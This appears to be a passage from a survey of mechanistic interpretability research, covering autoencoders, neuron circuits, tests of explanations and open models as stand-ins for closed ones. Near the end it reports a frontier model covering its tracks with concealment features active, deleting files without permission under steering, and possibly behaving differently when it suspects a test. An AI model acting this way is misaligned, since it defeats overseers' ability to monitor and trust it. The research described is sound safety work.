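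*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that autoencoders may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, such as when a researcher wants to learn what makes people click on a headline. In nearly all the negative results, the researchers already knew the concept and had labelled examples of it, which gave an obvious advantage to methods trained on those examples. The repaired classifier also fits this argument, since no labelled data separated gender from profession. This is a reasonable defence of autoencoders, but for a less ambitious purpose than the original one. They would suggest hypotheses for other methods to confirm, and would not have to divide a model into its true parts.

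### Carrying features from a small model to a larger one

Training an autoencoder for a large model takes a lot of compute, because the model has to process a great deal of text to supply the activations. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen et al., NeurIPS 2025) describes a way to reuse an autoencoder trained on a smaller model.

It relies on the affine maps described earlier. Let h_A be an activation in the small model and h_B the matching activation in the large one. The researchers fit one map in each direction:

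h_B ≈ M h_A + b

h_A ≈ N h_B + c

The new encoder first converts the large model's activation to the small model's space, then applies the old encoder. The new decoder applies the old decoder and converts the result back:

z = σ(W_enc (N h_B + c) + b_enc)

ĥ_B = M (W_dec z + b_dec) + b

Multiplying out the brackets gives an ordinary autoencoder for the large model. A feature with direction d in the small model has direction Md in the large one. The conversion requires no training beyond fitting the maps. The converted autoencoder is mainly useful as a starting point for further training, which then takes up to about 50% less compute.

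Some features transferred better than others. Chen and colleagues found a noticeable difference between semantic features, which concern meaning, and structural features, which concern the form of the text. Some kinds of functional features, which are defined by their effect on the computation, kept the same role in the larger model. The features most likely to be missing are those for abilities that only the larger model has, and these interest safety researchers most. Further training can add them, but researchers can't use the small model to find them.

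In practice, a university can do the resource-intensive early work on a small model and use its limited computing time on the large one.

### Back to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers lose by going without autoencoders, which can be expensive, incomplete and sensitive to the seed. Arora and Wu, who also worked on AxBench, wrote it with two colleagues at Transluce. They compared circuits made of autoencoder features with circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using the verb-agreement sentences from *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

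Earlier comparisons had made neurons look bad, partly because researchers measured the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix has mixed all the neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons themselves, before that matrix. The layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a model somewhat more likely to represent different things in different neurons. Nothing similar applies to the individual numbers in the output. Switching from the output to the neurons was enough by itself to make the circuits about 100 times smaller.

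They also used a better way of estimating each neuron's effect. The standard method averages gradients over a series of steps between two inputs, and the result can be noisy. Theirs treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed at their values for the current input, then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a single gradient:

effect of neuron v ≈ [v(x) − v(x′)] × ∂m/∂v

where x and x′ are the two sentences and m is the difference between the verbs' logits. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough. Setting all other MLP neurons to their averages left the model's preference for the right verb almost intact, and averaging out those 200 nearly removed it. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. Results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B pointed the same way.

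Verb agreement is a simple task, so the team also tried one from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku had activated features for Texas and then for Austin when asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The team traced 257 neurons for this question in Llama 3.1 8B and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as Haiku's features. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

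This is a rare example of a mechanism that researchers described first in a closed commercial model and then found in an open one. The match is looser than it may appear, because the team chose the 23 neurons by hand, knowing what Anthropic had found, and steering the "state" group did not change the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

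### "Neural networks are already clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are the right units to study. Cammarata had worked on the original circuits programme at OpenAI and helped find the examples that persuaded many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but now thinks those examples were misread.

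The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the model with a modernised architecture, keeping its size and data the same, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. This held for versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for different types. Superposition would instead predict that neurons in smaller versions combine unrelated things.

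For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the audit treats each sign, or "pole", separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started counted only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable, by its most generous measure.

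Cammarata attributes many of the apparently mixed neurons to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected unrelated things.

The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis, and Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the audit to ignore it. Ignoring weak activations is a serious limitation, because across many neurons they could together matter a great deal. As the results from random networks suggest, the 90% would mean more if neurons in an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B scored far lower.

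Other researchers were divided. Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture, and he thought Cammarata stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

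Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible because they measure different things. A researcher can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer, and Cammarata accepts that the role of combinations is an open question. Readable neurons also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so the residual stream could hold features in superposition even if most neurons did not.

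Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, and has promised the details in a companion paper. Few universities could repeat an audit at that size, but more could repeat one on Qwen3-32B, whose parameters take up 64 GB at two bytes each and fit on a single 80 GB GPU.

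## How researchers check whether an explanation is right

A wrong explanation of a small model doesn't help researchers understand a large one, and wrong explanations can be convincing. The first two teams to explain how neural networks combine permutations each tested their explanation, and both explanations passed, but a third team had to revise them. University researchers have therefore studied the tests too, and since 2025 several groups have found that some are much easier to pass than they seem.

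### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers judge circuits by three standards, all of which Wang and colleagues applied to the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small:

- A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when researchers ablate everything outside it.
- It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, including backup components.
- It is minimal if it includes nothing that the task does not need.

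The whole model is always faithful and complete, so those two standards mean little unless the circuit is also small.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use this formula for faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as a logit difference. N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 2.9 for the circuit and 0.5 for the empty circuit. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 80%. Dividing 2.9 by 3.5 would give 83%, but by that method an empty circuit would score 14%.

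A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 100% if it leaves out components that work against the correct answer, such as GPT-2 small's negative name movers. Leaving them out is fine if the goal is to learn what helps the model succeed, but not if it is to explain everything the model does. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. One is higher for circuits that perform better. The other, circuit-model distance, measures how far faithfulness is from 100% in either direction, averaged over circuits that range from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The best possible distance is zero, and a method whose circuits recovered nothing below 1% of the connections and everything above it would score about 0.01. A method therefore gets a better distance if its circuits are faithful with fewer connections.

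According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

### Causal abstraction

A faithful circuit shows which components matter, but not what they compute. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and colleagues developed a test for claims about computation, called causal abstraction. The researcher proposes an algorithm, matches one of its variables to part of the network, and checks whether changing both has the same effect. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with the school method for addition, which has a variable for the carried 1:

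1. The researcher picks the part of the network that might hold the carry.
2. The network processes 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and the researcher saves the activations of that part.
3. The network processes 17 + 25, where a 1 is carried, but the researcher overwrites that part with the saved activations.
4. In the algorithm, changing the carry from 1 to 0 changes the answer from 42 to 32. If the network also answers 32, the result supports the match.

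Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The test is hard to pass because the algorithm must predict a specific wrong answer. Prakash and colleagues used the same logic when they predicted that a swap would make Llama 3 70B answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories.

A variable rarely matches a distinct set of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm first checks whether each pair matches. Researchers could not find these two intermediate results in any group of neurons, but they found both after rotating the activation space so that each result lay along its own directions. Such a conversion is called an alignment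 map. Distributed alignment search uses gradients to find the rotation that gives the highest accuracy on the swaps.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

The search works only if the map cannot solve the task itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without limits on the map, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer.

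They tested this on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the indirect object task. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names in the sentence. When the map was a small neural network, accuracy reached 100% even on models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and it roughly followed the model's progress in learning the task.

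Geiger and colleagues compare the problem to an older one raised by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that if any map is allowed, almost any physical system can count as carrying out almost any computation. The reply is that a claim about an algorithm makes sense only relative to a limited set of maps, and that researchers should choose the set based on what they want the explanation to do, especially how well it helps them predict and generalise. Rotations were enough for the network that compares pairs. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map.

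Testing a map on new data exposes some false matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. They also point out that researchers who allow only linear maps would miss anything a model represents non-linearly.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that false matches can occur even when the map is limited to linear functions. One example uses the absurd claim that a model chooses between "is" and "are" by the gender of a noun. Suppose one direction in the model separates "man" (−3) from "woman" (+3), and an unrelated direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". "The man next to the counter" might then have the values (−3, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" (3, −1). If the map combines the two directions into one diagonal feature, replacing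 that feature in the first sentence with its value from the second adds 3 to both values, giving (0, 2). The verb changes to "are", as the claim predicts, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

These numbers are invented, but Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used distributed alignment search with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. High accuracy on swaps is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Experiments that swap whole activation vectors, as Prakash and colleagues did in Llama 3.1 405B, avoid this particular problem because they don't use a learned map.

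### Many explanations for one network

Even without a flexible map, more than one explanation may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network so small that they could check its possible circuits one by one. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this through several combinations of simpler logical steps, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

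The team first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as Wang and colleagues had done. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps, an average of about 536 each. The team then started from algorithms, as in causal abstraction. They tested only two candidates but found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network with perfect accuracy on swaps, including matches for both algorithms.

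The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow the options to one either.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. The networks were also tiny. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but nobody can make a full count in a language model. The team argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would.

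How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer may be happy with either of two circuits if both predict how a model will respond to new inputs and interventions. But whether the circuit found is the only one matters a great deal to someone checking if a model has a hidden way of producing a dangerous behaviour.

### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for chance matches, and they used the absurd result to warn others against doing the same.

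Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same kind of problem. They collect cases in which saliency maps, probes, autoencoders and causal methods all gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The autoencoders on random transformers described earlier are one example. They think the deeper cause is that more than one explanation often fits the data, so methods can easily find a false one.

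Their direct remedy is to repeat the analysis on random copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 20 random copies matches the real model's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

The team applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 20 random copies each time:

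- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random copies.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies, and by much less than a comparison with guessing had suggested.
- **Locations of places in Pythia 160M.** Here the team randomised the layers but kept the trained token vectors. Much of the geographical information was already in those vectors, but the model's last layers still did clearly better than the random ones.

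The sentiment result shows that comparing a probe with guessing is too easy a test, because even a random network preserves information about which words are in a review. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since one copy out of 20 scoring well by chance is enough to make a result non-significant.

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar". It can rule out an explanation that would fit any network, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained model. They want researchers to make that distinction by treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions the explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. They would then report the range of explanations that fit the data, much as researchers report a confidence interval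 for a clinical trial. This part of the proposal has no worked example yet.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers have usually tested new methods with tasks and measures they chose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues, most of them from universities including the Technion and Northeastern, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which gives everyone the same tasks, prompts and scoring measures. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its main tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC test. Researchers can submit methods to public leaderboards, which use a private test set.

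The first track compares methods for finding circuits. A form of edge attribution patching did best overall. It estimates each connection's effect from gradients, as Tigges and colleagues did for the Pythia models. Circuits of connections did much better than circuits of whole components. The table shows the lowest circuit-model distance that any method achieved on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Best method | Random circuit |
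|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| ARC, easy questions | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| ARC, hard questions | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The methods did best on the two tasks that researchers had already studied most and worst on the hard science questions, which are closest to what people use large models for.

Patching every connection exactly did not always beat the estimates. It had the best score for indirect objects in GPT-2 small (0.02, where lower is better), but in Qwen2.5 0.5B it scored 0.49, compared with 0.01 for the best gradient method. The team used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and patching connections one at a time can miss their joint effects.

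The second track uses interchange interventions to compare methods for finding a variable. Distributed alignment search was the most consistent method. In Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy in finding the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question averaged 77% across layers, compared with 66% for selected individual dimensions of the activations and 58% for selected autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues expected it to do best because it was the only method that learned its directions from the proposed algorithm.

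No method found good evidence of a carried 1. The best accuracy at any layer was 65% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for Gemma 2 2B were no better than chance. This fits the earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no sign of carrying when it added 36 and 59. However, the models may represent the carry in a way these methods cannot detect.

A competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop later invited new entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear maps did substantially better at finding variables. These methods may have found variables that linear methods miss, but Sutter and colleagues showed that more flexible maps can raise this score even when the network does not use the algorithm. The improvement is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison with random networks. Distributed alignment search calls for the same caution, since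 parasite features can pass the test that the benchmark uses to rank it.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Since an explanation can pass any single test for the wrong reasons, Barez and colleagues recommend using several. Their 2026 framework has five dimensions, and they ask researchers to report all five, along with failures and simple baselines.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
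| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects? | Compare each component's score with the effect of ablating it. |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Count the prompts on which the components have a meaningful effect. |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Repeat the analysis with new random seeds and reworded prompts. |
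| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the task? | Ablate them, then ablate everything else, and check other tasks. |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | See whether people predict the model's behaviour better with it than without it. |

Specificity is the part of causal validity that circuit studies most often leave out. Barez and colleagues define it as the effect of an intervention on the target task divided by the sum of its effects on all the tasks tested. If disabling some heads lowers the score by 3 on the target task and by 0.5 on each of two others, the specificity is 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. If it lowers all three scores by 3, the specificity is 0.33. Measuring specificity would be a useful check on the first-layer heads that Venkatesh found critical in Qwen2.5.

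The framework sets no minimum score, and Barez and colleagues accept that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. They also warn that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources in large studies.

### What the tests cost on a large model

Checking a circuit takes much less compute than finding one. To measure faithfulness, a researcher needs only the full model's score, the circuit's score and the score with everything ablated. This takes three runs per prompt if the replacement activations are already saved, which is feasible on any open-weight model that fits in memory.

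The amount of computation needed to find a circuit depends on the method. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each, so patching every head once takes 16,128 runs for a single pair of prompts. The model has about 129 million possible connections between heads in different layers, and patching each of those at one run per second would take four years. Edge attribution patching typically needs only five gradient steps, whatever the size of the model, though the gradients take extra memory. Mueller and colleagues found that exact patching became too slow as models grew, and that learning which connections to remove needed too much memory.

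Interchange interventions on whole activation vectors need little enough compute to run on the largest open models, as the belief experiments on Llama 3.1 405B showed. Distributed alignment search needs more because it trains a separate map for each layer and token position. Covering 126 layers and two positions would take 252 rounds of training, each computing gradients through part of the model.

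The dead salmon test is simple, but it repeats the whole analysis on each random copy of the model, so a researcher using 20 copies does everything 21 times. That is manageable for a probe, but not for a large autoencoder that takes weeks to train. The test is also awkward on a shared service such as NDIF, which would have to load the random copies specially. Shuffling the labels takes less computation and needs only saved activations, but it just compares a probe with guessing, a test that BERT's sentiment probes would have passed.

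Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit for XOR, but researchers can't do this for any language model. They can instead repeat a search with different seeds, prompts and types of ablation and see how much the circuits differ. This can show that an explanation isn't unique, but it can't prove that it is unique.

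## Open models as stand-ins for closed frontier models

All the tests in the previous section require access to a model's internals, which the companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini do not generally give to outsiders. Outsiders who want to explain how one of these models reaches an answer have to study an open-weight model and assume the closed one works the same way. Even a perfect explanation of the open model could be wrong about the closed one, and outsiders cannot run the experiment that would reveal the mistake.

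Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta call this the surrogate problem in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026). They looked for ways to measure how well an open model (the surrogate) matches a closed one (the target), including some that need no access to the target's internals. Meta has published their code.

### What outsiders can measure

Some companies let programmers see the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens. If a question has to be answered "true" or "false", two of these probabilities are enough to calculate the log-odds:

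ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

This equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, so an outsider can obtain the quantity that researchers usually measure in activation patching. It is also a dot product, ℓ = z · v, where z is the model's final vector after normalisation and v is the difference between the directions that the last matrix uses for "true" and "false".

The researcher removes one sentence of the prompt at a time and records how much the log-odds change, to find out which parts matter. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.1, so the log-odds are 2.08. Without the second sentence, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25, and the log-odds fall to 0.69. The sentence's attribution is the difference, 1.39.

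Chlenski and colleagues compare models at three levels, which are their answers (as log-odds), the attributions for those answers, and their internal responses to removing a sentence. They score agreement with r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The third level requires access to both models' internals.

The researchers studied eleven models from four families. They ran five on their own hardware: Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They queried the other six remotely: three larger Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models do not provide any token probabilities.

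An outsider could try to get around this by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but 1,000 repetitions can't measure log-odds beyond about 7, the value for 999 answers of one kind and one of the other. GPT-4.1's log-odds sometimes exceeded 30, which corresponds to odds of about ten trillion to one.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. Across all pairs of models, the median agreement was 0.718 on answers and 0.451 on reasons. The closest pair, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.956 on answers and 0.826 on reasons. Pairs that combined one of the five models the team ran itself with one of the six it queried remotely had medians of 0.669 on answers and 0.404 on reasons, and none of these pairs exceeded 0.555 on reasons.

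The team compared all 55 pairs of the eleven models in seven settings, for a total of 385 comparisons. The settings included other question sets and a version of BoolQ with single words removed instead of sentences. In 360 of the comparisons, the models agreed more on answers than on reasons. The gap was widest when the team removed single words, where median agreement on reasons was 0.168.

Part of this gap comes from how the team calculated agreement on answers. Suppose two models' log-odds average +3 when the correct answer is "true" and −3 when it is "false", and vary randomly and independently by about 1 around those averages. Over all the questions r² is 0.81, even though within each group of questions one model's confidence doesn't predict the other's. The high score reflects only that both models usually answer correctly. Attributions are less prone to this problem because each one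 is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so a constant offset cancels out.

Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on narrower sets of questions.

| BoolQ questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
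| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly disappears once the correct answer is held fixed, and it reverses on questions that both models answer correctly. The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping only those questions removes half the range of each model's log-odds, which by itself tends to lower a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues present the comparison on those questions as a diagnostic to read alongside the overall results.

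An earlier version of *Surrogate Fidelity*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, stated without this qualification that agreement on answers substantially overstates agreement on behaviour. The later figures support the narrower claim that two models can get the same questions right and still rely on different sentences. An r² of about 0.45 is well above the 0.175 that the team obtained by shuffling the attributions, and well below the ceiling of at least 0.913 that it estimated from repeated measurements. An open model's attributions therefore help predict a closed model's, but leave more than half of the variation unexplained.

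### The access–validity inversion

In these experiments, researchers learned less about the target by looking inside a surrogate than by only querying the target. Chlenski and colleagues call this unexpected result the access–validity inversion. The measurements that required the most access were very similar across models, but they were poor guides to which sentences mattered.

The open models were very similar in which sentences received the most attention, averaged over all heads and layers, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Simply removing sentences from the surrogate's prompt and seeing how its answer changed predicted those attributions far better.

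The geometry helps to explain the difference. Removing a sentence moves the final vector by some amount Δz, and the effect on the log-odds is

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the direction v that separates "true" from "false". Suppose that removing a sentence moves the final vector by 10 units in each of two models, and that v has length 1 in both. If the cosine is 0.4 in one model and 0 in the other, the log-odds change by 4 in the first and not at all in the second. The open models agreed well on the size of the movement (a median of 0.843) but poorly on its alignment with v (0.201). A researcher who measured only the size would conclude that the models respond to the text in the same way.

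The inversion has been shown only for these particular internal measurements, which are crude. An average over all attention heads would hide most of what Wang and colleagues discovered about the indirect object circuit, in which different heads do different jobs. The comparison also favored one method, because the goal was to predict the effect of removing sentences and only that method measured the effect directly. One of the internal measurements did better on a fairer test, which excluded the instructions and ignored the sign of each attribution. On that test, the size of the movement in one model accounted for 42.5% of the variation in another.

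Chlenski and colleagues did not try activation patching, steering vectors or autoencoder features, and they say that removing sentences may be the wrong test for claims about circuits. Their results give good reason not to treat similar attention patterns as evidence of a shared mechanism. No one has yet tested whether a circuit found in an open model also exists in GPT-4o.

### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

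A surrogate can work better on some questions than it does on average. Chlenski and colleagues tested how often Qwen2.5 14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o in their set, identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of the questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for an overlap rule such as choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining questions, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time.

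The same pattern held for all six models the team queried remotely, with success rates of 76–86% on the strongly supported questions and 43–53% on the others. Results were similar when Llama 3.1 8B was the surrogate. But the surrogate's confidence in its answer did not predict when its explanation would carry over.

Surrogates are therefore most reliable when one sentence states the answer, but they are least needed then because a person can usually find the answer without a model's help. In the harder cases, where the answer depends on several sentences or on knowledge outside the passage, the open model was wrong about the closed one roughly half the time.

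### How frontier models differ from the models usually studied

The systems in these comparisons are also well behind the frontier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and every model had to answer immediately with a single word, which is not how people use the best models of late 2026. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a model with always-on reasoning that can use tools, run several subagents in parallel, and write up to 128,000 tokens in reply to a prompt of up to a million tokens. *Behold Mythos!* also reports that Anthropic has not disclosed the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods. Outsiders therefore cannot list all the ways the model differs from a possible stand-in.

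Four differences besides size are likely to matter for interpretability. One is the use of mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of their MLP blocks. This routing is hard for standard methods to handle because a slight change to an activation can abruptly switch a token to a different block. Gradients describe the effects of small, smooth changes and do not capture the switch, so edge attribution patching could miss an important connection. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the eleven models in the surrogate study, is a mixture-of-experts model, but the team only queried it remotely.

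Companies also now train their models for a long time with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Du and colleagues' results on facts and refusal showed that the effect of post-training depends on the behaviour, and Chlenski and colleagues found a case where the effect was large. In the base versions of Qwen2.5, the log-odds for true and false answers stayed near zero at every size up to 32 billion parameters. In the instruction-following versions, the log-odds for true and false answers separated, and the gap was wider in larger models. The base models may not have treated the prompt as a request for a one-word answer, but a researcher who studied only the base models would have found almost no signal to explain.

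A circuit diagram describes how a model computes one token. A reasoning model writes intermediate results, reads them back through attention and builds on them, so the computation behind its final answer may run through thousands of tokens. Saving the residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B after every layer for a text of 128,000 tokens would take about 530 GB. The written reasoning is easier to read than activations and may be enough for many purposes, but a model's account of its own computation can be wrong, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it adds numbers.

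The last difference is that companies increasingly build models to act as agents, which work for hours, read files and web pages, and decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a 30-hour run that produced a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If such an agent does something harmful near the end, the cause may be a file it read many hours earlier. Activation patching requires matched prompts, which are hard to construct for a run in which each action changes what follows.

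These differences also exist among open models. DeepSeek-R1 combines mixture-of-experts layers, reinforcement learning and written reasoning, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months on capability tests. The larger gap is between frontier models and the older, simpler models that most academic papers have examined.

### What companies have found inside their own models

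Companies that build frontier models can study them directly instead of using stand-ins. Their reports are the most direct evidence of whether ideas from small models still work in frontier models, and Anthropic has published many of the most detailed reports.

Besides addition, researchers working on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 traced multi-step reasoning that the model did not write down, planning ahead in poetry, and circuits shared between languages, according to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website.

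Anthropic has since used several tools on a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, a commentary on the company's technical report, describes the model writing code to clean up after its own actions. Features related to concealment were active at that moment, and a separate tool that puts activations into words produced the phrase "avoiding detection". The commentary warns that such tools can hallucinate, but agreement between two is better evidence than either alone.

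In the same report's steering experiments on earlier versions of the model, adding vectors for peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering therefore has strong effects in a frontier model, but a vector's label does not reliably predict them.

Anthropic also planned to use steering as a product safeguard. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of those models' technical report, the company announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests and steer the model, without telling the user, to avoid helping people develop rival frontier models. After strong criticism, it dropped the hidden intervention within 48 hours and now visibly switches the user to a weaker model. Critics objected to the secrecy, so the episode provides little evidence of how well steering would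 have worked.

The most recent figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each test, and a judge scores the evidence for various internal states from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the tools connect the state to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6 for awareness of being tested, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

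These percentages depend on the judgement of the investigator and the judge, and no outsider can repeat the audit. cheema also objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. If a model acts more cautiously when it suspects a test, its test results are too favourable, and counting the transcripts in which it is suspicious does not measure by how much. Interventions could help, because researchers can suppress the representation of being tested and see whether the model behaves differently.

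Most of the ideas behind this work appeared first in small models.

| Idea | Early demonstration in language models | Later use in a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | A one-layer transformer, and Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Tracing a task through a circuit | GPT-2 small (124 million) | Chinchilla (70 billion), Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Steering vectors | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Claude Mythos Preview |
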